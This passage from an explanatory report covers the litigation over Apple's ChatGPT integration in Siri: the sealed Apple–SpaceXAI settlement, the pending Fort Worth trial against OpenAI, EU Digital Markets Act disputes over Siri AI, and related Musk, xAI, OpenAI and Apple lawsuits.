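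American judges disagree about when a party should be able to obtain a confidential settlement between others. Some require only that the settlement be relevant. Others require a more specific reason, because secrecy is often part of what the settling companies bargained for. The court found that this settlement wasn't relevant at all, so OpenAI would have lost under either approach.

This may have been unfair to OpenAI, whose lawyers had not read the whole agreement. The judge had, and is neutral, but a judge who reads a document in private may miss what an opposing lawyer would notice. The Supreme Court made this point in *Alderman v. United States* (1969), a case about secret recordings, when it said that an innocent-looking phrase can mean a great deal to someone who knows the facts better. For example, a technical clause about how Siri hands requests to other chatbots could look routine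 to a judge but be very interesting to OpenAI.

Pittman could have let OpenAI's outside lawyers read the agreement and barred them from describing it to their client, as courts often do in disputes between competitors. But OpenAI competes with SpaceXAI and does business with Apple, so it would have had commercial reasons to want the terms whatever they meant for the lawsuit. If the agreement contained nothing about the ChatGPT deal, there was little reason to take even a small risk of a leak. The refusal seems reasonable on that assumption, but only the judge, Apple and Musk's companies can check whether it is true.

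The ruling may not be final. A judge can change a discovery decision while the case is ongoing, and OpenAI would have a better argument if, for instance, an Apple witness's trial testimony suggested a continuing arrangement with SpaceXAI. An immediate appeal would have been very difficult because appeals courts usually hear discovery disputes only after the whole case is over, when OpenAI would have to show that seeing the settlement could have changed the result.

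### Did the judge stop Musk from dropping Apple?

The claims against Apple had ended, though some coverage suggested otherwise. On 16 September, AppleInsider ran an article headlined *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). Its summary added that the judge was "demanding to be told what's going on", and according to the page's title, he was compelling Musk to explain the request.

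Pittman had granted the dismissal two days earlier, on Monday, before OpenAI filed its emergency motion and before anyone had to hand over the settlement agreement. He later ordered Apple and Musk's companies to provide copies because OpenAI had asked to see the terms.

A settlement between big companies with their own lawyers normally doesn't need a judge's approval. Pittman had to agree to the dismissal, but he didn't have to decide whether the deal behind it was a good one. Judges do have to approve settlements in class actions, where lawyers settle on behalf of people who may never have met them, and in most antitrust cases that the US government settles.

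Pittman could still have changed his mind, because the suit against OpenAI was continuing and a federal judge can usually revise earlier orders until a case ends completely. If the settlement had revealed some kind of fraud on the court, he could have considered bringing Apple back, but nothing like that happened. Two days after its first article, AppleInsider reported the actual outcome under a much more accurate headline, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

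The dismissal ended every claim against Apple, including those about Siri and the smartphone monopoly. AppleInsider's first summary also called the case against Apple an "App Store dispute", but the App Store was only one part of it.

### The case against OpenAI since September

The suit, filed in 2025, continues before Pittman in the Fort Worth division as X Corp and SpaceXAI v. OpenAI. New filings are easiest to find by docket number, 4:25-cv-00914-P, because the names of the case and one of the plaintiffs have changed but the number has not.

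A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report from late November. The month may be more reliable than any particular day. Pittman originally scheduled the case for a four-week docket, a list of cases that a judge expects to try during that period, and criminal trials generally go first. If the new date works the same way, the trial could easily start a few weeks after the docket opens.

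The jury will have six to twelve members. Unless X Corp, SpaceXAI and OpenAI agree otherwise, a verdict for either side must be unanimous. If the jurors can't agree, the judge can order a new trial.

As of 26 November 2026, the case was still heading for a jury. Pittman could still rule on summary judgment first, and has said he would rather decide the issues at that stage. A ruling for OpenAI on every claim would cancel the trial, while a narrower one, for example on the conspiracy claim alone, would shorten it.

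Before a trial like this, each side typically also asks the judge to exclude the other's expert witnesses. These requests can matter as much as summary judgment, because a plaintiff whose economist is excluded may be unable to prove what the relevant market is. Pittman will probably also have to decide how much jurors should hear about Apple. They need to know about the ChatGPT deal to follow the case, and some will wonder why only one of the companies that made it is a defendant.

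OpenAI has named Gary Bornstein, co-head of litigation at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, as its lead trial lawyer. It also has a team from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz that includes Stephen DiPrima and Kevin Schwartz. John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead for X Corp and SpaceXAI, alongside lawyers from Axinn Veltrop and Stone Hilton, 凤凰网 reports.

Law360's page on the original case against Apple and OpenAI lists Wachtell and Axinn but not Cravath or Bartlit Beck, so those two firms probably joined later. Hiring them suggests that each side is taking the trial seriously, but the two sides could still settle. Companies often negotiate while hiring trial lawyers, since a credible threat of going to trial helps them get better terms.

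Bartlit Beck is best known to the public for a 2018 trial over Harvard's admissions policy. The firm's side lost that trial, which a judge decided without a jury, but won in 2023 when the Supreme Court ruled against considering race in college admissions.

Bornstein's best-known current case is against Apple. He and his Cravath colleague Lauren Moskowitz represent Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, in its long fight over the App Store. Epic accuses Apple of using its control of the iPhone to hold back competition. If Apple were still a defendant in Fort Worth, Bornstein would have to defend the ChatGPT deal alongside a company he is suing elsewhere.

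## Does Apple still favour ChatGPT on the iPhone, and do any rules forbid it?

Apple still favours ChatGPT, but less than it did when X Corp and xAI sued. In autumn 2026 ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot built into Siri, and people who wanted Grok still had to download an app. But Siri had become much better at answering questions itself, with help from Google, so ChatGPT's place inside it was worth less. US law has no specific rule against the arrangement. The EU has a law that comes closer to forbidding it, though that law was mainly meant to stop big companies favouring their own products.

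### Siri now runs on Google's models

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple said its agreement with OpenAI would not change. Musk also objected to the Google deal, calling it "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google", which also owns Android and the Chrome browser.

Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* argued that Apple had to team up with Google because ChatGPT and its competitors had caught it off guard. Apple says Siri AI reached customers on 14 September, which was also the day X Corp and SpaceXAI dropped their claims. More languages followed on 26 October, and Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported further Siri features the same day.

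Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot, but the deal doesn't put that chatbot into Siri. Siri AI answers questions under its own name, and users may never know that Google was involved. Anyone who wants the Gemini chatbot has to download it, as with Grok.

This also affects the argument about data. Apple says Siri AI runs on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling harder requests on remote servers without exposing people's data. If that keeps users' questions from Google, Google can't learn from them as the plaintiffs said OpenAI could. OpenAI doesn't receive them either, so fewer iPhone prompts go to ChatGPT as Siri AI improves.

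Apple signed the Google deal while the ChatGPT integration was running, so any exclusivity in its contract with OpenAI evidently didn't stop Apple from using a competitor's models inside Siri. But Apple could still have promised to keep other companies' chatbots from appearing there under their own names, and Grok's maker wanted Grok to appear that way.

### What remains of the ChatGPT integration

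ChatGPT's biggest advantage in the older Siri was that Siri suggested it, even to people who hadn't thought of using a chatbot. In macOS 27, ChatGPT now answers only when the user specifically asks for it, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026). The iPhone's iOS 27, released alongside it, probably works in much the same way. It also has a separate Siri app that starts with Siri but lets the user switch to ChatGPT at any time, according to Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026), which described a test version in June.

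People who already like ChatGPT can still reach it easily, but people who never think of it are less likely to come across it. The latter were probably more valuable to OpenAI, because people who already like ChatGPT would have found it anyway.

OpenAI was unhappy with the integration even before these changes could have had much effect. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 September that OpenAI had described disappointing results in filings in the Texas case. It also noted that iPhone owners had to go through several steps to turn ChatGPT on.

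OpenAI is accused of gaining a monopoly through its deal with Apple, which gives it a strong incentive to call the deal a failure, so the numbers behind its complaint matter more than the complaint itself. The complaint does fit the rough estimate that Siri supplied well under one per cent of ChatGPT's prompts. X Corp and SpaceXAI can answer that the deal may have kept Grok out even if it disappointed OpenAI.

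| What an iPhone owner wants | How to get it in August 2025 | How to get it in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer from Siri | Ask, though Siri managed only fairly simple requests | Ask Siri AI, on a recent enough iPhone outside the EU |
| An answer from ChatGPT | Accept Siri's suggestion, ask Siri for ChatGPT by name, or use the ChatGPT app | Ask Siri for ChatGPT by name, switch to it in the Siri app, or use the ChatGPT app |
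| An answer from Grok, Claude or the Gemini chatbot | Use that chatbot's app or website | Use that chatbot's app or website |

### Could Grok still get into Siri?

Before Apple's June announcement, there were rumours that an iOS 27 feature called Extensions would let people add other chatbots alongside ChatGPT. Apple didn't announce it. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, called it a very important feature that was still missing.

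Apple seems to have built at least part of it. On 14 September, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described code that someone using the name "pdfu" had found in iOS 27. One mechanism, Model Delegation, lets Claude appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes a settings page where users could choose which company's model handles writing and makes images.

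The code is in private frameworks, the parts of the system that Apple reserves for its own software. It shows that Apple has prepared for several chatbots, but Apple may still not let them in, because companies often delay or abandon features after writing code for them. The headline mentions Claude and ChatGPT but not Grok. As of mid-November, Apple's list of Apple Intelligence news had no headline about a second chatbot joining ChatGPT.

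Separately, Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* tells developers that their apps can use Claude, Gemini or any other language model that meets a technical standard. The maker of a recipe app could presumably use Grok to suggest dinners, if SpaceXAI or somebody else wrote the code to connect it. But this wouldn't make Grok available in Siri, because people would be using it through the recipe app.

If Apple let in every chatbot that met published requirements, it could defend its present conduct much better, and a court would have less reason to order changes. Its past conduct would be harder to explain, because Apple would have shown that it could safely offer several chatbots, and people would reasonably ask why it took nearly two years or more.

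### Who can still challenge Apple in the United States?

The dismissal doesn't stop other companies from suing Apple. A chatbot company harmed by the ChatGPT deal would normally have four years from the harm to sue, and the deal reached iPhones in December 2024, so there is still plenty of time. iPhone owners could also sue, though they would struggle to show that they had lost money on a free feature.

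The more serious threat to Apple is a case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in March 2024, in the federal court in New Jersey. They accuse Apple of illegally keeping a monopoly in smartphones by holding back products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone. The complaint gives five examples:

- **Super apps:** Apple allegedly restricted the small programs that run inside them.
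- **Cloud gaming:** It allegedly blocked services that run demanding games on remote computers, so that players don't need an expensive phone.
- **Messaging:** It allegedly made messages between iPhones and other phones worse than they had to be.
- **Smartwatches:** It allegedly limited how well other companies' watches work with an iPhone.
- **Digital wallets:** It allegedly stopped other companies from offering tap-to-pay.

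The first example is almost the same as X Corp and xAI's super app theory. The Justice Department also puts Apple's share of US smartphones at more than 65 per cent. It adds a narrower market of "performance smartphones", the better and more expensive models, and says Apple has more than 70 per cent of that market.

The government is in a stronger position to make this argument. Unlike X Corp and xAI, it doesn't have to show that a smartphone monopoly injured it, and it investigated Apple for years before suing. Its complaint quotes an Apple manager who warned that letting super apps become the main way people use their phones would "let the barbarians in at the gate". X Corp and xAI needed this kind of evidence about Apple's motives.

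Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the government's case on 30 June 2025. Apple had argued, as it later did in Texas, that the law doesn't require it to share its technology with competitors on their terms. At the time, both sides expected discovery to last into 2027, so a trial was far off.

Apple has changed some of its conduct since the government sued. In November 2025, for example, it offered a reduced 15 per cent commission to developers of small programs that run inside other companies' apps, which makes it easier to build something like a super app on the iPhone. Apple can use such changes to argue that a court order is no longer needed, but they don't settle whether its earlier rules were legal.

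The government's case won't directly test the ChatGPT deal. It was filed almost three months before Apple announced the integration, and it relies on Section 2, not Section 1. A government victory could still help another chatbot company sue Apple, because under US antitrust law a final judgment that the government wins after a trial can serve as evidence against the same defendant in private suits. The company could then start from the finding that Apple had a smartphone monopoly, and would mainly have to show that the ChatGPT deal helped protect it.

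### Why has the EU never designated a virtual assistant?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, sets rules for the largest technology companies in advance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service. The company then has a list of duties for that service, and the Commission doesn't have to prove harm each time. A US antitrust plaintiff, by contrast, has to define a market and prove harm to competition, often years after the event.

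The law covers ten kinds of service, including operating systems, app stores, browsers and virtual assistants such as Siri. A service of one of these kinds is subject to the rules only if it qualifies. The Commission presumes that it does if its owner is big enough and it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For an assistant, the business users are developers who make apps for it or make their apps work through it.

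Companies can argue against designation, as Apple did when it reported its advertising and maps services to the Commission in November 2025. The Commission agreed that they shouldn't be designated (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds if it thinks businesses depend on it, as it did with the iPad's operating system.

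Constantin reported that the European Commission had not designated any virtual assistant by September 2026. One likely reason is that in 2023, when the Commission made its first designations, people mostly used assistants to set timers and play music, and few businesses depended on them to reach customers. Another is that the Commission could already regulate much of what Siri does by regulating the iPhone's operating system. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says existing duties apply to any AI built into an already designated service.

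In March 2026, European commercial broadcasters wrote to Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, asking the Commission to designate smart television systems and assistants, including Siri. They relied on the route the Commission had used for the iPad. Broadcasters have an interest in this because viewers who ask an assistant for something to watch may never see a channel it leaves out.

The Commission published its first review of the DMA a month later, on 28 April. It found the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it, Constantin writes. *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, by the US law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the Commission thought it was too early to do so. The Commission also said it would enforce the law where AI services were part of designated services or could count as virtual assistants. So it declined to create a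 separate category for AI, but it could still designate Siri or ChatGPT under the existing category for virtual assistants.

### Would the DMA have helped Grok?

Constantin's claim that "Europe wrote a rule for this argument before anyone made it" is only partly right. The most relevant duty, Article 6(7), requires Apple to give other companies access to the same iPhone features as its own services get. This helps a chatbot company that wants to compete with Siri, but X Corp and xAI complained that Apple had favoured ChatGPT, a product it doesn't own.

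The App Store rules fit that complaint a little better. Apple must offer developers fair and non-discriminatory terms of access to the store, so a developer with evidence of slow or biased app reviews might have a case in Europe. Winning wouldn't necessarily get its app onto a list of recommendations.

Designating Siri would make a bigger difference. Under Article 6(3), Apple would have to ask people, when they first used Siri, which of the main available assistants they wanted as their default. Apple already has to do this for browsers. According to the Commission, Mozilla reported that Firefox use on iPhones and iPads roughly doubled in France and Germany after the browser choice screen arrived. Firefox started from a small share, so doubling it didn't threaten Safari. But Grok also has a small share, and a place on the assistant choice screen could help it more than being one of several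 chatbots available through Siri.

### Why European iPhones went without Siri AI

Apple and the Commission are already in dispute over assistants under the existing rules. Apple announced on the day it presented Siri AI that iPhones and iPads in the EU wouldn't have it when iOS 27 came out. Apple wrote in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Commission wanted any assistant to have nearly unlimited access to a person's device, including the ability to read messages, buy things and control other apps. Apple warned that criminals could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords and photographs.

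Apple had proposed a go-between called the Trusted System Agent, which would pass requests from other companies' assistants to the phone and let those assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the go-between gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described this as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months. He said it would have denied other assistants an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Another official, Rita Wezembeek, said Apple had "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday", MLex reported. The Commission insists that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching Siri AI, as long as others get equivalent access and the user consents. Its spokesperson called the decision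 "Apple's and Apple's only", in a reply quoted by Euronews (2026).

An assistant that can read messages and spend money is riskier than an ordinary app, and security researchers have shown that outsiders can trick AI systems into misusing such access. The DMA lets Apple protect against this, provided its measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. But 18 months is a long head start in the AI business, and many people would have got used to Siri AI before they could try another assistant in its place.

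Apple's security argument would also be more convincing if it had held Siri AI back from the Mac in the EU. Apple said EU customers would get it there, though Pixel Envy points out that outside software has always had fairly free access to the Mac. The legal difference is that the Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac's.

The delay may have preserved an advantage for OpenAI in Europe that it has largely lost elsewhere. If Apple left the older Siri unchanged on European iPhones, Siri there still suggests ChatGPT.

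Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. A headline called the talks "constructive" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but Siri AI remained blocked. Earlier in June, Apple had said it had no date for a European launch on iPhones.

The Commission has gone further with Google. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must open Android to other companies' AI assistants, and in April it proposed that these assistants should be able to work with the apps on a phone, for example to send an email or order food. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by 27 July. The decision would apply only to Google and would not itself impose a fine, but it would give a fair idea of what the Commission might ask of Apple. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10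 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 31 August the Commission also designated ChatGPT, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about risks such as illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function now needs risk assessments and independent audits. The designation doesn't oblige Apple to open Siri. But the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the DMA's user threshold, so OpenAI might one day have to open up its own service.

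SpaceXAI could bring its own case under the DMA, either by complaining to the European Commission or by going to a national court. A Texas judge's order doesn't settle what European law requires of Apple. But the settlement might rule out both options if SpaceXAI promised in it not to bring claims anywhere in the world.

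## What other lawsuits set Musk's companies, OpenAI and Apple against one another?

Three other cases, all in federal courts in California, have set these companies against one another. Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and a judge permanently dismissed the case in June. In July Apple brought a trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which was still its partner on the iPhone and its co-defendant in the Texas antitrust suit.

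| Who is suing whom | Where | Accusation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and xAI against OpenAI and Microsoft | Oakland | OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose and, with Microsoft, broke antitrust law | Musk lost the charity claims; the antitrust claims have had no trial |
| OpenAI against Musk, as a countersuit | Oakland | Musk harassed OpenAI and made a sham bid for its assets | No trial yet |
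| xAI against OpenAI | San Francisco | OpenAI got xAI's secrets by hiring its staff | Dismissed with prejudice; xAI has appealed |
| Apple against OpenAI, its hardware company and two former Apple employees | California | They took Apple's secrets to speed up OpenAI's work on devices | Gathering evidence |

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding purpose

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018, and OpenAI began setting up a for-profit business the next year. Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case that June without explanation, and filed a similar one in August, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* shows that xAI is also a plaintiff in the second case.

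Musk argued that he had donated to OpenAI on the condition that it remain a non-profit and be open source, publishing its software for anyone to use. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence was unclear but refused in January 2026 to dismiss the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

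Musk's November 2024 complaint had 26 claims. Just before the trial, he dropped the fraud claims, which left two claims to try, plus a linked claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI. He sought up to $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board.

The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. On 18 May it took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for both claims, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The claims were for breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. The claim against Microsoft depended on the charitable trust claim, so it failed too.

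The time limits were two and three years, depending on the claim. Counting back from August 2024, a claim was too late if Musk already knew about the alleged wrongs before August 2022 or August 2021, respectively. According to The Ringer (2026), his old tweets and emails suggested that he had felt betrayed years before those dates. Musk testified that he came to the realisation in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The jury evidently didn't believe that this made his suit timely.

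The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently. Fortune (2026) reported that she accepted the verdict immediately and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Her decision is difficult to appeal because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about who knew what and when.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask permission to appeal without waiting for the trial court to resolve the remaining claims.

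OpenAI can't use the same defence in Texas, because X Corp and xAI sued well within the four-year limit for antitrust claims. The testimony from Oakland could be more useful to OpenAI. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, pointed out that witnesses had testified at length that competition in AI was fierce, which would make it harder for Musk to prove antitrust claims. OpenAI can make the same point against the Texas claim that it monopolised chatbots. But the testimony doesn't answer the complaint about Siri, because companies can compete fiercely to build the best model while one of them has an unfair advantage in getting its chatbot onto phones.

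### The antitrust claims still waiting in Oakland

The Oakland case also includes antitrust claims that the jury didn't consider. One is that OpenAI and Microsoft stopped OpenAI's investors from funding competitors such as xAI. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Gonzalez Rogers had seen no evidence of this. Another concerns Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, both of whom had also held roles at OpenAI. US law restricts people from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

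The judge put the antitrust claims on hold in April 2025 so that the charity claims could go to trial quickly. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims. They doubted the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had offered at trial.

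In October 2025 OpenAI described the Texas antitrust claims as "overlapping" with those in California. The Texas claims concern Apple's contract, while the California claims concern what OpenAI told its investors, but both raise the question of how much power OpenAI has in the AI business. If a jury in Fort Worth decides that question in March 2027, the winner will probably ask Gonzalez Rogers to treat it as settled, so X Corp and SpaceXAI would be taking a risk in Oakland as well as in Texas. She would have to consider whether both cases involved the same market.

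### xAI's trade-secret suit

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other trade secrets when they left for OpenAI. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). A company isn't automatically responsible when someone it hires has taken files from a previous employer. xAI needed to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, or that the former employees had used the secrets at OpenAI.

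xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused on 9 March and said it should have investigated properly before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

The revised complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, whom xAI has also sued separately. It alleged that OpenAI encouraged a new hire to talk about work at a previous employer. Lin dismissed the complaint on 15 June, this time with prejudice. She found that asking new staff about their past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets,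 and that she thought it would be "futile" for xAI to continue.

On 13 July xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). Federal trade-secret law lets a court order this if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. OpenAI said xAI's real aim was to discourage its own employees from moving to OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*, 2026).

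Companies often sue sincerely on thin evidence, so losing twice doesn't prove bad faith. Lin has apparently not ruled on the request. A million dollars matters little to either company, but OpenAI would gain a lot from a judge's finding that one of Musk's companies had sued it in bad faith. Even then, Pittman might not let the Texas jury hear about that finding.

Lin was stricter with xAI than Pittman was in Texas. She wanted specific allegations about what OpenAI had done before the case could continue, whereas he let X Corp and xAI start collecting evidence. But the Texas case was easier to plead, because Apple and OpenAI had publicly announced the agreement at issue.

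The trade-secret suit gave OpenAI another reason to resist handing over its source code in Texas. In January 2026, xAI was accusing OpenAI in a San Francisco court of benefiting from stolen code, but had no facts showing that OpenAI had used any. If xAI's lawyers had obtained OpenAI's code through the Texas suit, they might have searched it for signs of xAI's code, although protective orders usually forbid using evidence from one case in another.

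### Apple's suit against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees. Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, co-founded io Products, a hardware startup that OpenAI bought in 2025. Apple alleges that the defendants ran a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information and use it to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*.

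Six weeks earlier, Apple and OpenAI had jointly complained to the Texas court that X Corp was refusing to schedule depositions. From 10 July until Apple left the Texas case on 14 September, the two companies were partners in the ChatGPT integration, co-defendants in Fort Worth and opponents in California. Companies can continue to do business while suing each other. Apple kept buying parts from Samsung after suing it in 2011 for copying the iPhone, because different people handle purchasing and litigation.

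The dispute still made it awkward for Apple and OpenAI to defend the case together. Co-defendants often agree to share legal research and strategy, which their lawyers can do without giving the plaintiffs a right to see it. Sharing takes some trust, which is harder to maintain after one defendant has accused the other of theft. The dispute may also be one reason Apple settled with Musk's companies.

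The California suit bears more directly on the conspiracy claim in Texas. X Corp and xAI alleged that Apple and OpenAI had each agreed to protect the other's monopoly. But Apple now says OpenAI was using Apple's secrets to make devices, which could one day compete with the iPhone. OpenAI can argue to a jury that a company would not try to compete with a monopoly it had agreed to protect. SpaceXAI can answer that the alleged agreement dates from 2024 and that partners in a conspiracy can fall out later.

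In October a judge let Apple have testimony from OpenAI employees and some related documents, but not everything it had requested, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). On 14 October OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple, alleging that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given them to Apple. OpenAI asked the court for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

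This is awkward for OpenAI, which had told Lin in July that xAI's suit over departing employees "should never have been filed". But OpenAI asked to investigate before making a formal claim, as Lin said xAI should have done. Neither Apple nor OpenAI has proved its accusation, and both may run into the problem that defeated xAI, because each will have to show what the company it accuses did, not just what an employee took.

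### Are Musk's lawsuits harassment?

OpenAI has accused Musk of harassment since before the Texas suit began. On a page about Musk that was still online in November 2026, OpenAI writes that he has spent years harassing it with "baseless lawsuits", and that courts have seen them "for what they are". As evidence, it cites the Oakland verdict, Lin's dismissal of the trade-secret suit and a decision in May by Brazil's competition regulator to dismiss another complaint.

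The trade-secret suit fits this description best. xAI twice failed to explain what OpenAI had done wrong, even though the judge had told it exactly what was missing.

The Oakland verdict doesn't fit nearly as well. OpenAI says the jurors found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". They did hear weeks of evidence, but the verdict form shows that they only answered questions about whether Musk had sued before the deadline. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and a late claim can still be justified. If the charity claim had been baseless, Gonzalez Rogers could have thrown it out in January instead of letting it go to trial.

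After he lost, Musk made roughly this argument on X. He wrote that the judge and jury had ruled only "on a calendar technicality" and that the only question was when OpenAI's leaders had stolen a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that the jury left the main question open, but that also means the verdict did not establish the theft. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, though she had let his case go to trial over OpenAI's objections.

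The deadline is relevant to Musk's motives. If he believed for years that OpenAI had betrayed him, and sued only after founding a competitor in 2023, that supports OpenAI's view that he was acting as a competitor. His attempt in 2025 to buy the non-profit's assets for $97 billion with a group of for-profit investors also supports that view. Musk can point out that he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and not to himself, but taking $134 billion from OpenAI and its partners would have helped xAI whoever received the money.

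Musk's complaints about big AI partnerships also have some substance. Swift and Wilts note that although he appears to be the only private litigant to have challenged them broadly, federal antitrust enforcers have examined them too. The Texas suit doesn't look baseless so far either. It survived OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and Apple settled it, though nobody outside the deal knows whether Apple paid anything.

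OpenAI also countersued Musk in April 2025, alleging that he had harassed it through his posts, his lawsuits and what it called a "sham bid" for its assets. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that August that the claims were legally sufficient to go ahead, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. To win, OpenAI will need evidence that Musk never meant to complete the purchase, a question the May trial didn't cover.

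## Why did X Corp and SpaceXAI drop Apple?

X Corp and SpaceXAI haven't said why they dropped Apple, and Apple hasn't said why it settled. The few documented facts are that the companies signed a confidential settlement, Apple didn't oppose the dismissal, and a judge who read the agreement found it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI. On the day of the dismissal, Constantin wrote that "Nobody has said what was agreed", and the terms stayed undisclosed because the court refused to show them to OpenAI.

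In *Musk's X Corp and xAI Walk Away From Massive Apple Lawsuit*, Qureshi (2026) pointed out that the plaintiffs' filing left open whether anybody paid anything and whether Apple had promised to treat rival AI models differently on its devices. He also wrote that Apple was getting "a free pass". That may be right, but he had no way of knowing, because the one-line motion would be the same whether Apple had paid $500 million or nothing.

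Every explanation is an inference from timing and from what each side stood to gain. A good one has to account for why the plaintiffs dropped Apple after suing it for more than a year, and why they kept suing OpenAI over the same contract.

### Did Apple pay?

Money is the most common reason to settle. X Corp and xAI sought billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025), and even a defendant that expects to win has reason to pay something to avoid the risk of losing that much.

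Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides gave the plaintiffs a 5 per cent chance of winning $2 billion from Apple, and that each expected to spend $20 million on the trial. On average, Apple would lose $120 million, made up of $100 million in damages and $20 million in costs. The plaintiffs would gain $80 million after their own costs. Any settlement between $80 million and $120 million would therefore leave both sides better off than a trial. But if both sides thought the chance of winning was close to zero, the plaintiffs would be better off dropping Apple without payment, as long as Apple didn't ask them to cover its court costs.

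The second version is at least as plausible as the first. By September the plaintiffs had failed to get Apple's files on smartphone competition, and two foreign governments had refused to help with the super app theory. But Apple had ordered its lawyers to fight over whether Tim Cook would have to testify, as Jarvis reported in April. It might have paid a fair amount to keep him and its internal emails out of a public trial.

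### What SpaceX has to tell its shareholders

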